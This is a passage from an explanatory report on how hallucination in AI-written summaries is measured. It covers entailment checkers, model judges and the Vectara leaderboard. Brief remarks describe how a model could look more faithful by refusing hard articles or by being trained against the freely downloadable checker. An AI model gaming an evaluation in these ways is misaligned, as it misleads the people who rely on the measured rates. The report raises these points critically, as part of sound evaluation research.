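| HHEM-1.0-Open (184M) | 76.0 / 78.9 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 54.4 / 56.5 | 59.3 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 59.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | 73.2 / 76.6 | 67.7 / 64.4 | 60.9 / 69.4 | 66.7 / 52.6 | 67.1 / 65.8 |
| AlignScore-base (125M) | 69.5 / 73.8 | 60.2 / 57.6 | 51.7 / 65.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 | 60.5 / 62.1 |
| AlignScore-large (355M) | 73.9 / 72.7 | 67.9 / 52.8 | 56.1 / 57.4 | 62.8 / 50.3 | 65.2 / 58.3 |
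| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (355M) | 75.7 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 66.3 | 67.6 / 54.4 | 61.6 / 55.0 | 68.8 / 62.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 74.3 / 79.9 | 73.3 / 79.4 | 76.9 / 78.8 | 60.1 / 55.7 | 71.2 / 73.5 |
| TrueTeacher (11B) | 71.8 / 77.6 | 56.5 / 61.6 | 58.5 / 57.4 | 59.8 / 53.3 | 61.7 / 62.5 |

On FaithBench, HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% on whole summaries, which is close to guessing, and 66.7% claim by claim, the best result of the seven. HHEM-2.1-Open and TrueTeacher helped select FaithBench's articles, and Tamber and colleagues warn that this may have lowered their scores on whole summaries. But AlignScore and the MiniCheck models, which were not used in the selection, scored only 50.3% to 55.7%, so the summaries are evidently hard for this whole class of checkers. HHEM-2.1-Open also scored only 64.4% on whole RAGTruth summaries, even though it was trained on another part of RAGTruth.

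Model size explains little of the difference between the checkers' averages here. TrueTeacher is the largest of the seven and has one of the lower averages. In its developers' tests, it had transferred from one news collection to another, but council meetings differ from news far more than those collections differ from each other. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger member of the MiniCheck family, has the best average under both methods.

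Splitting summaries into claims helped every checker on FaithBench but hurt most checkers on AggreFact. Many AggreFact summaries are a single sentence, so splitting them helps less, and each extra claim can trigger another false alarm. On LLM-AggreFact, which tests single sentences, splitting them into smaller facts raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4. It also multiplied the cost by two to four.

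### Claims that checkers get wrong

Checkers that compare single sentences can't properly confirm a claim when its evidence is spread across several. For example, they can't confirm that the Bergen pool will be shut for about eight months, because the opening and closing months are in different sentences. Larger chunks help only when both facts fall in the same chunk. Checkers can also wrongly accept a claim because most of it matches the source. *MiniCheck* cites an interview summary that says airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse about weather and rejected only the one about labour, so a quarter of the claim is unsupported. MiniCheck's training targets such cases, but the paper notes that its benchmark doesn't require a checker to combine widely separated evidence. The scores above are therefore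 weak evidence of how well checkers handle long reports.

Pronouns can mislead a checker that reads each sentence alone. Suppose a summary of the Bergen story introduces the mayor and continues, "She voted against the plan." On its own, that sentence matches the one about Councillor Dahl and passes, but in context "she" means the mayor, who didn't cast that vote. A language model can replace pronouns with names before the check. *MiniCheck* tested this with GPT-4, which rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight checkers tested became more accurate. The researchers suspect that checkers often guess correctly what a pronoun refers to, though they still expect the step to matter for more complex texts.

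*Numbers.* One summariser wrote that the game *Space Invaders* "was developed in Japan back in 1970", when the article said the late 1970s. Kryściński and colleagues found that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors in the summaries they studied. Almost everything else in a sentence with such an error may match the source. Correct numbers can also be hard to check. If a company reports revenue of $1.2 billion in the first quarter and $1.3 billion in the second, a summary can correctly give $2.5 billion for the half-year, but the checker has to do the addition because that figure isn't in the source. Some metrics have separate rules for numbers. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, accept sums like this one and any figure within 5% of one in the source. That tolerance allows for rounding, but it would also accept a summary that changed the cost of the Bergen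 repairs from 14 million kroner to 14.5 million.

*Reasonable inference.* One of MiniCheck's constructed claims is that a woman married James Ballard in Spean Bridge. The document mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding, though many readers would assume that they also married there. Three of the developers independently labelled a sample of such examples, and each agreed with their eventual consensus only 85% to 88% of the time on average. On claims like these, a checker's verdict depends on how strictly its training examples were labelled.

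### Ranking systems and judging single summaries

A checker that is often wrong about individual summaries can still rank summarisers correctly, because random errors partly cancel when averaged over many documents. Suppose a checker flags 60% of unfaithful summaries and 20% of faithful ones, and two systems each write 100 summaries, of which 5 are unfaithful for system A and 30 for system B. On average, the checker flags 22 of A's summaries (3 unfaithful and 19 faithful) and 32 of B's (18 unfaithful and 14 faithful), so it will usually be right to rank A first. But 19 of the 22 warnings about A are false, so the checker is of little use to someone deciding which of A's summaries to trust.

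Averaging doesn't remove checker errors that vary by system. If B copies most of its sentences from the source, the checker may wrongly flag fewer of its summaries. If the checker's specificity on B's summaries were 95%, it would flag about 21 or 22 of them, and the two systems would look equally faithful.

The Composite Hallucination Index (CHI), developed by Katwe and colleagues, measures overlap between texts rather than entailment. It extracts names, quantities, and relations of the form "who did what to whom" from the source, the generated summary and a human-written reference summary. It scores the overlap separately for names, quantities and relations, then combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. On SummEval, CHI's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66 across the systems' averages but only 0.08 across single summaries. MiniCheck's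 correlations were 0.41 and 0.38. Katwe and colleagues conclude that CHI is better for choosing a model, and MiniCheck for flagging a bad summary.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the two levels use different human ratings. The system-level figures compare each metric with the average of SummEval's four ratings, while the summary-level figures use consistency alone. When the system-level comparison also uses consistency alone, the correlation drops to 0.25 for CHI and 0.35 for MiniCheck. With only 16 systems, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that either metric ranks systems by faithfulness. CHI did best on relevance, at 0.70, which makes sense for a metric that rewards agreement with a reference summary and penalises omissions. The paper's worked examples are also unreliable, because they include sub-scores as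 high as 0.95 when the paper's formula allows a maximum of about 0.64.

Checkers are also hard to compare on SummEval because most of its summaries have full marks for consistency, and many of the summarization systems copy heavily from the article. MiniCheck gave seven of the 16 systems a perfect average, so it couldn't rank those seven against each other. Some of the apparent errors on single summaries may also be mistakes in the human labels, since Atasoy and colleagues overturned many of those labels.

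HHEM's record on newer models is little better. Tamber and colleagues compared its leaderboard ranking of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on human labels that counted every type of hallucination. The two rankings differed on the order of 16 of the 45 pairs of models, while a random ranking would differ on about 22. The leaderboard uses many more articles than the 75 in FaithBench, which could account for some of the difference.

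## How accurate are model judges, and what do their errors do to a measured rate?

A general language model can check summaries without special training. The prompt supplies the source, the summary and a definition of a hallucination, and the model returns a verdict. Such a *model judge* is easy to set up and change, but its accuracy is uneven. Even a fairly accurate judge can produce a hallucination rate several times too high when hallucinations are rare.

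### Two ways to ask for a verdict

One kind of prompt covers the whole summary at once. For example, the prompt that Atasoy and colleagues wrote for their relabelling work defines a hallucination as information the article doesn't support. It has no separate yes-or-no question, so if the model copies out any passage as unsupported, that counts as a verdict of hallucination. The model gives its reason first because the team wanted the reason to guide the decision.

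The other kind works through a list of claims. RAGAS and FActScore, two widely used methods, have a language model break a text into claims and check each one, as *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes. RAGAS checks claims against the supplied context, and FActScore applies the same idea to long texts. The score is a simple share:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims.

The Bergen summary, with two supported claims out of five, would score 0.4. The score depends on what the prompt lets the judge count as support. *HalluScan* (2026) uses this formula, but its prompt allows general knowledge as well as the supplied context, so the judge could count the remark about Norway's west coast as supported, which would raise the score to 0.6.

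Tamber and colleagues tested both approaches with six models and three prompts, on the four datasets they had used for the entailment checkers. With the RAGAS prompt, every judge checked a list of claims that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted. With the other two, the judges assessed the whole summary. One of these comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google leaderboard, and the other is a 2023 prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the average balanced accuracy across the four datasets, then the figure for FaithBench alone.

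| Model judge | Claim list | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 / 57.9 | 60.9 / 52.6 | 65.7 / 53.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8 / 64.3 | 67.4 / 55.2 | 75.3 / 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 / 60.3 | 58.6 / 60.9 | 58.2 / 51.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 / 58.9 | 74.4 / 66.6 | 73.2 / 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 65.9 | 77.4 / 62.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 72.1 / 67.4 | 75.0 / 68.8 | 76.2 / 63.3 |

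GPT-4o's best prompt had the highest average score, 77.4%, about four points above Bespoke-MiniCheck, the best entailment checker in the same tests. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored 85.1% on the RAGTruth summaries and 62.5% on FaithBench. The FaithBench score may be lower because GPT-4o, with the step-by-step prompt, had helped select that benchmark's articles. Llama 3.1 8B scored nine points higher when it checked a list of claims instead of the whole summary, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did better on average with whole summaries.

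### Newer judges

All six of those models are now old, but later ones have not scored much higher. GPT-4 reached 75.3% on LLM-AggreFact in 2024. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on the benchmark's leaderboard was 79.5% in November 2026, though the benchmark has grown from ten datasets to eleven since 2024. Hobbs and Hinson also ran an unnamed frontier model on 2,992 of the claims, and it scored 79.6%. Their own product, which combines that model with two others, scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error.

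*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same collection. The 95% interval is wide, from 68.8% to 78.8%, because some of the eleven datasets contributed very few unsupported claims (RAGTruth only four). Raising the reasoning effort added only 0.3 points, although the prompt told the model not to reason in its reply.

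Some of this plateau may come from problems with the labels, since the six leading systems all have similarly low scores, between 59.0% and 60.6%, on ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets. Larger models are also not always more accurate judges. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker with 8 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across twelve sets of claims, eleven of them from LLM-AggreFact.

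Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge tends to make. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,675 RAGTruth responses, not all of them summaries. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider, a cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability, both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. People had labelled 35% of the responses hallucinated, but with these error rates, GPT-6 Sol would give a rate of about 52% and Perplexity Decider about 26%.

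*Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used two model judges to check the same 1,000 summaries by a small model for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 flagged none of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 25.5%. Five annotators then reviewed 100 cases on which the judges disagreed. They sided with Claude in 84% of these cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. Those figures total more than 100%, so the annotators must have accepted both assessments in some cases, but GPT-5.2's rate of zero was clearly wrong.

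A judge's stated confidence helps only modestly in finding its mistakes. Across five kinds of hallucination, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

### Six kinds of metric compared

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 as a judge with five older kinds of metric: word overlap, similarity of meaning, a trained evaluator of consistency, question answering, and an entailment classifier called Critic. It also combined several of the six into one score. The study covered 37 language models from five families and four datasets of dialogue and question answering. It included no summaries, so its findings apply here only by analogy.

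GPT-4 agreed best with people on average. Its weighted F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the test sets. Guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56. Critic scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues, which resembled its training data, and 0.49 on another. Most of the metrics correlated weakly with one another, so a model's rating may depend on which metric is used.

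Metrics could agree without distinguishing hallucinated responses from faithful ones. On two dialogue sets, the consistency evaluator and one of the similarity measures gave the same correct labels more than 80% of the time because both labeled every response hallucinated, and most of the responses in those sets were. This is the "mirage" in the paper's subtitle. Only GPT-4's scores improved consistently as the tested models grew larger.

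The study also compared *decoding* methods, the rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search keeps several likely continuations and picks the best. Both produced fewer hallucinations than methods that draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the difference was statistically significant on nearly every metric. Further training the models to follow instructions also reduced hallucinations, as measured by the more reliable metrics.

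### FaithJudge: giving the judge human labels

Showing a judge how people labelled similar text can make it more accurate. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge on this idea. Its prompt contains the article, other models' summaries of it, and the passages annotators marked in those summaries, with their labels and the relevant parts of the source. The judge then assesses a new summary. On FaithBench, which has ten summaries per article, the team could test the judge on each summary using the other nine as examples.

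With examples in the prompt, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench's Unwanted and Consistent summaries was 84.0%, up from 68.8% with the best prompt that had no examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with examples, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60.8%, about the same as without them. A majority vote among three other models scored 80.7%, so the team kept o3-mini as the only judge. On RAGTruth's summaries, the examples raised accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9%.

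FaithJudge still misses errors, passing 74 of the 396 Unwanted summaries, or nearly one in five. For three of the weaker models, it flagged fewer summaries than annotators had labelled Unwanted. Adding more examples to the prompt raised its sensitivity considerably and lowered its specificity slightly. Its verdicts on milder cases were still split almost evenly, with 38 of 67 Questionable summaries and 34 of 84 Benign ones flagged.

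FaithJudge can be strict, as an example published by Tamber and colleagues shows. A news story called a chemical "reportedly carcinogenic" and said there were "no reports" of casualties from an earlier explosion at a plant. Grok-3's summary dropped both qualifications, and FaithJudge flagged both changes. It also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the plant had only been planned for that city. That last flag is debatable, since, according to the article, the backlash led the local government "to relocate the factory".

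FaithJudge works only for articles that already have annotated summaries. That is enough for a leaderboard, because every new model can summarize the same articles. Anyone using it on their own documents would first have to pay people to label several summaries of each document.

### Do judges favour their own output?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines *self-preference* as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. Some researchers use the term more broadly to include a preference for models from the same family or company. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that found a family preference when judges scored answers against a rubric, and others that warn that simple comparisons do not separate bias from quality.

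There is little direct evidence on faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues collected 511 responses from each of three models on their leaderboard's summarising, question-answering and data tasks, then had the models judge one another's responses. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Writer of the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
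| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked its own responses first. Gemini flagged o3-mini's responses slightly less often than its own, o3-mini ranked Gemini first, and Llama ranked itself last. Llama placed itself only 16 responses behind o3-mini, while the other two judges put that gap at 41 and 43. This might be a trace of favouritism, or it might only mean that Llama is worse at separating good responses from bad ones. The differences in strictness are far larger. Gemini's responses have a hallucination rate of 6% by Gemini's count and 14% by Llama's.

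Two studies of other tasks also found no evidence that judges favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for quality by subtracting both the human score and the other judges' average from each judge's scores. The remaining family preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from chance. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge came from the same company as one of the four models that recommended titles. Compared with human labels, its measured rate was off by 4.1 points for that company's model and 3.9 points for the others. The judge was not told which model had produced each title, a precaution that is easy to copy.

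These tests don't rule out blind spots that judges share with the models they grade. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* argues that a judge may miss a plausible falsehood for the same reason that another language model wrote it. Using judges from several companies would offset favouritism, but it would help less with shared blind spots if all language models tend to produce and miss the same falsehoods.

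### From a judge's errors to a measured rate

A judge flags some unfaithful summaries correctly and some faithful ones by mistake, and the measured rate is the sum of the two:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The "true" rate here is the one human annotators would report. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries, a sensitivity of 81.3%, and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones, a specificity of 86.7%. Suppose it had the same error rates on 1,000 other summaries, of which 50 were unfaithful. It would flag about 41 of those 50, along with about 126 of the 950 faithful ones. The measured rate would be about 17% instead of the true 5%. About three in four of the flagged summaries would be faithful.

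The table applies the formula to FaithJudge and to the two judges that tied on RAGTruth.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured if true rate is 0% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 81.3 | 86.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1 | 71.2 | 28.8 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 48.4 |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 22.8 |

When nearly all summaries are faithful, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because every faithful summary is a chance for a false alarm. Perplexity Decider misses almost a third of the errors, yet its estimate is the closest when the true error rate is 5% or 10%, partly because its misses and false alarms cancel out. It is therefore useful for estimating a rate but poor at catching individual errors.

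The formula also explains how FaithJudge can miss errors and still overstate the rate of unfaithful summaries. Its missed errors and false alarms cancel out when about 42% of summaries are unfaithful. In FaithBench, 66% of the tested summaries are unfaithful, so FaithJudge understates the rate there. With the same rates of missed errors and false alarms, it would overstate the rate for ordinary summaries, which are less often unfaithful.

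Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Each extra percentage point in the true rate adds only (sensitivity + specificity − 1) points to the measured rate, which is 0.68 points for FaithJudge. If a model's true rate fell from 10% to 5%, its measured rate would fall only from 20% to 17%.

### Correcting the rate, and why the correction often fails

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

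true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With FaithJudge's figures, a measured rate of 16.7% becomes (0.167 − 0.133) / 0.680, or 5%, the true rate.

In practice, specificity has to be estimated. FaithJudge's estimate comes from 203 summaries and has a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 91%. The corrected rate in the example is −2% at the lower end of that interval and 11% at the upper end, so the result is consistent both with a model that makes no errors and with one that makes an error in every ninth summary. If half of the summaries were unfaithful, the same uncertainty would only move the corrected rate between about 46% and 53%. Estimating a specificity near 87% to within one point would require about 4,400 labeled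 faithful summaries.

Corrected rates can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, this happened to three of the four corrected rates on one catalogue, where only three human labels were available for estimating specificity. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when this denominator is small, as it is for a judge only a little better than guessing. For a metric that flags everything, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which examples people should label to narrow it.

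Low sensitivity creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of customer-transaction agents detected about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases without any false alarms, the true rate would be about 50%. If a judge flags no cases, we learn almost nothing about the true rate, because either there are no errors or the judge can't detect them. GPT-5.2 flagged none of those 1,000 summaries, evidently because it couldn't detect their errors.

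The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new material as on the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption for its own data, where it used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct verdicts on 65,704. The assumption often fails for summaries. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests, the same system caught 58% of the unsupported claims in news summaries and 93% of those in a set of Wikipedia claims. FaithBench has so few easy cases that error rates measured on it are an especially poor guide to error rates in everyday use.

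FaithJudge's own results confirm that its FaithBench error rates don't carry over. If its specificity were 86.7% everywhere, as it was on FaithBench, it would flag at least 13.3% of any large set of summaries, even if all of them were faithful. But it flagged only 180 of the 1,800 summaries (10%) that twelve models wrote of RAGTruth articles, so its specificity there must have been at least about 90%. Correcting that 10% with the FaithBench figures would give an impossible −5% as the true rate of unfaithful summaries.

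People can instead label a sample of summaries from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, PPI++, which starts from the share of the sample that people label unfaithful and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find 6% of 200 summaries unfaithful, while the judge flags 18% of those 200 and 16% of the model's full output. Because the judge flags a smaller share of the full output, PPI++ lowers the estimate by up to two points, to as low as 4%. It gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The method doesn't need error rates from another dataset, but people must label new summaries for every model.

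## What does the Vectara leaderboard measure, and what does it report?

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard ranks language models by how often an automatic checker, HHEM, flags their summaries. Vectara publishes these rates without correcting them against human labels, so they include any mistakes HHEM makes. The leaderboard started in 2023 and covered more than 130 models by May 2025, according to Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara.

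### From article to rate

Vectara gives each model the same articles with the same prompt, collects one summary of each article, and has HHEM compare the two. HHEM returns a score between 0 and 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Two figures follow:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles summarised

answer rate = articles summarised / articles supplied

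If a model receives 1,000 articles, refuses 20, and has 49 of its 980 summaries flagged, its hallucination rate is 5% and its answer rate is 98%.

The hallucination rate is therefore a share of summaries, not of sentences or claims. A long summary with one wrong date counts the same as one invented from start to finish. In January 2024, eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) reported that the two leading models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, "both hallucinate about 3 percent of the time". HHEM had flagged about three in every hundred of their summaries, but the phrase could be misread to mean that 3% of what they wrote was false. If each summary had ten claims and errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.3% of claims.

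The cutoff also hides the checker's confidence, since scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both count as one hallucinated summary. With this cutoff, the summary about *Boyhood* would have passed under the first version of HHEM and failed under version 2.1.

Under the current prompt, the model must write a concise, factual summary using only the passage. It must not infer anything or draw on its own knowledge, and the summary must keep the passage's tone and never exceed 20% of its length. Because these instructions exclude even true background information, the source-only rule is a fair standard here.

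The ban on inference is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness. The Bergen news item entails that the pool will be shut for about eight months, but a model has to infer it. HHEM compares the summary with the article and doesn't check whether the model followed the prompt, so it should accept that statement if it recognises the inference.

The length limit allows 15 words for the 77-word Bergen item, enough for one short sentence, and 4,800 words for a 24,000-word article. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries but describes no penalty for going over the limit. Since longer summaries are more likely to contain at least one error, a model that writes very little can rank above one that is equally accurate per claim and includes more information.

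### What refusals do to the rate

The hallucination rate leaves out refusals so that they don't count as false statements, but this also gives a model a lower rate if it declines the hardest articles. Suppose a model would have 5% of its summaries flagged on 900 easy articles and 40% on 100 hard ones. If it summarised all of them, its rate would be 8.5%. If it refused the hard ones, its rate would drop to 5%, even though it was no more accurate. Only its answer rate of 90% would show the difference.

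On the early leaderboard, Vectara similarly removed some documents that certain models refused to summarise. According to a note on the leaderboard, quoted by eDiscovery Today, this filtering made GPT-4 Turbo appear to tie with GPT-4.

When Vectara launched its new leaderboard, its chart of the 25 best models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. This excludes the models that refused most often, but a model with a hallucination rate of 3.3% and an answer rate of 95% could still have had a rate of 8.1% if it had answered everything. Every refused article would have to have produced a flagged summary, which is unlikely, since the prompt tells models to decline text that is unreadable or insufficient.

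Vectara has probably also changed how it counts refusals. Tamber and colleagues describe a rule that treated any reply of five words or fewer as a refusal. The current prompt gives models a fixed seven-word sentence to use when they can't summarise a text, which the old rule would not count as a refusal.

### Why Vectara replaced the articles

Awadallah and Mendelevitch, in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, announced a new set of articles in November 2025.

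| | Original set | Set introduced in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median of 217 words, with half between 42 and 424 | From 50 to about 24,000 words (up to 32,000 tokens) |
| Material | BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail, Wikipedia and similar sources | Business, education, finance, law, medicine, politics, science, sports, stocks and technology |
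| Access | Public | Private |

Many of the original articles were so short that they hardly needed a summary. A quarter had 42 words or fewer, and a text that short contains few facts for a model to confuse. Vectara also excluded articles with objectionable or explicit content, because models might refuse to summarise them.

By 2025 the best models were making almost no errors that HHEM could detect on these articles. A copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* from 12 August 2025 lists Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B at 0.6% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%, a difference of one summary in about 1,000. The 95% interval around a rate of 0.7% runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, so the order of the leading models was largely a matter of chance. Vectara gave two reasons for the change: this clustering of scores and the longer documents that models can now process.

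Rates were much higher on the new leaderboard. HHEM flagged 3.3% of the summaries by the best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and more than 10% of those by several well-known models. Vectara attributes the increase to the longer and more difficult articles. This probably explains much of it, because within the new set HHEM also flags more summaries of long or complex articles.

The prompt and the checker changed along with the articles. The original prompt told the model that it was a chat bot answering questions from a passage, and asked for a concise summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The new prompt drops the request to cover the core information and adds the length limit and the ban on inference. In May 2025, Tamber and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard used the free HHEM-2.1-Open as its checker. The new leaderboard uses Vectara's commercial model.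 A more sensitive checker would raise the rates even if the summaries stayed the same.

Running the new checker on summaries of the old articles would show how much of the increase came from the checker, but the announcement doesn't include that test. The best published rates were about 3% in January 2024, 0.6% in August 2025 and 3.3% that November. They can't be read as a single trend, because each comes from a different version of the checker, and the last also comes from different articles.

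### Complex texts and subject categories

Vectara labels 3,792 of the new articles as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. Its announcement doesn't define these labels but gives an example of each. The low-complexity example is a news article in which a writer with panic disorder describes a first attack at age 19 and asks mental health professionals how to stop one. The high-complexity example comes from a technical manual and explains how a processor decides where to load its software from when it starts.

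The second text has many details that are easy to mix up. The processor reads 16 input pins when it resets. Pins 0 to 4 set the order in which it tries possible sources, pins 5 to 7 are reserved, and pins 11 to 15 control how it communicates with memory. A summary that assigned the wrong function to one group of pins would sound just as plausible as a correct one. The passage also refers readers to several tables for the actual settings, so a model without those tables might fill in the settings from memory.

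At launch, HHEM consistently flagged a larger share of summaries for the high-complexity articles, and that share also tended to rise with article length. Vectara charts complexity and length separately, and complex articles may also be longer, so these results don't show how much each contributes. HHEM may be less accurate on technical writing. If it wrongly flagged faithful summaries of manuals more often than those of news articles, the measured rate for complex texts would be higher even if the models were equally faithful on both.

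The overall rate is an average over this mixture. If HHEM flagged 6% of a model's summaries of simple articles and 14% of its summaries of complex ones, the leaderboard would show about 10%. That would be too high an estimate for someone who summarises only simple news stories and too low for someone who summarises only technical manuals.

Vectara also found that rates differ fairly consistently between subject categories, though not every model follows the same pattern. A model's rate in one category is less precise than its overall rate. If the articles were evenly divided, each category would have about 770, and a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Small gaps between two models on legal articles, for example, may therefore be due to chance. The categories group articles by subject, so the rate for medicine may not apply to a hospital's patient notes.

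### Rates in late 2026

The table gives two rates from the launch announcement and six from 22 October 2026. The October figures come from copies of the leaderboard on websites other than Vectara's, so they are less certain than the launch figures. The 95% margin of error is approximate and applies to a model that summarised all 7,731 articles. It covers only chance variation in the choice of articles, not HHEM's mistakes.

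| Model | Developer | Date | Summaries flagged (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finix_s1_32b | Ant Group | October 2026 | 1.8 | ±0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | November 2025 | 3.3 | ±0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | October 2026 | 4.2 | ±0.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | October 2026 | 6.5 | ±0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 8.7 | ±0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 9.9 | ±0.7 |
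| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 12.1 | ±0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 13.6 | ±0.8 |

Vectara also reports each model's answer rate and average summary length, which readers need in order to judge how far a low hallucination rate reflects refusals or very short summaries.

The largest developers' models seem to have improved only slightly in the year after the launch. In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table are below 10%, though Claude Opus 5.5 is only just below it. Gemini 4 Argon is 1.5 points below Gemini 3 Pro. All four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have higher rates than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a year earlier. These comparisons assume that Vectara used the same version of HHEM throughout.

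With so many articles, chance is unlikely to explain most of the gaps in the table. Even the 1.2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly larger than random variation would usually produce. Differences in how HHEM scores the two models' writing could still explain a gap of that size, and using more articles would not rule that out.

HHEM flagged only 1.8% of finix_s1_32b's summaries, the lowest rate on the leaderboard, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. If its false-alarm rate were no higher for Claude Opus 5.5, false alarms would account for at most 1.8 of that model's 9.9 points. At least about 8% of its summaries would then be unfaithful, or about 14% if HHEM caught only 60% of the unfaithful ones. The leaderboard would be more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. But HHEM may give more false alarms for models that depart further from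 the article's wording, in which case the limit for one model would not apply to another.

### What outsiders can check

Vectara kept the original articles in a public file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone could compare a flagged summary with its source and decide whether HHEM was right. Developers could also train or adjust their models on the articles Vectara used to rank them.

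The new articles are private to prevent this, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a May 2026 profile of the project by the software company DEV.co. As a result, outsiders can no longer reproduce the rates or check individual verdicts. Developers could also still train a model to write text that HHEM scores as faithful, because HHEM-2.1-Open is free to download and the commercial version may well give similar text high scores.

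Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, because high hallucination rates help it sell access to HHEM and the Vectara Hallucination Corrector. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both to companies that need to reduce hallucinations. This interest isn't evidence that Vectara has skewed the results, and its own staff helped to publish the poor scores of the free HHEM models. Still, Vectara both chooses the articles and runs the checker. It could allow an independent test without making the articles public by giving an outside team private access to a random sample of them, with several models' summaries, to label by hand. The sample should include summaries that HHEM passed as well as those it flagged, so that the team could count both the errors HHEM missed and its false alarms.

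## What do FACTS Grounding and other public leaderboards measure?

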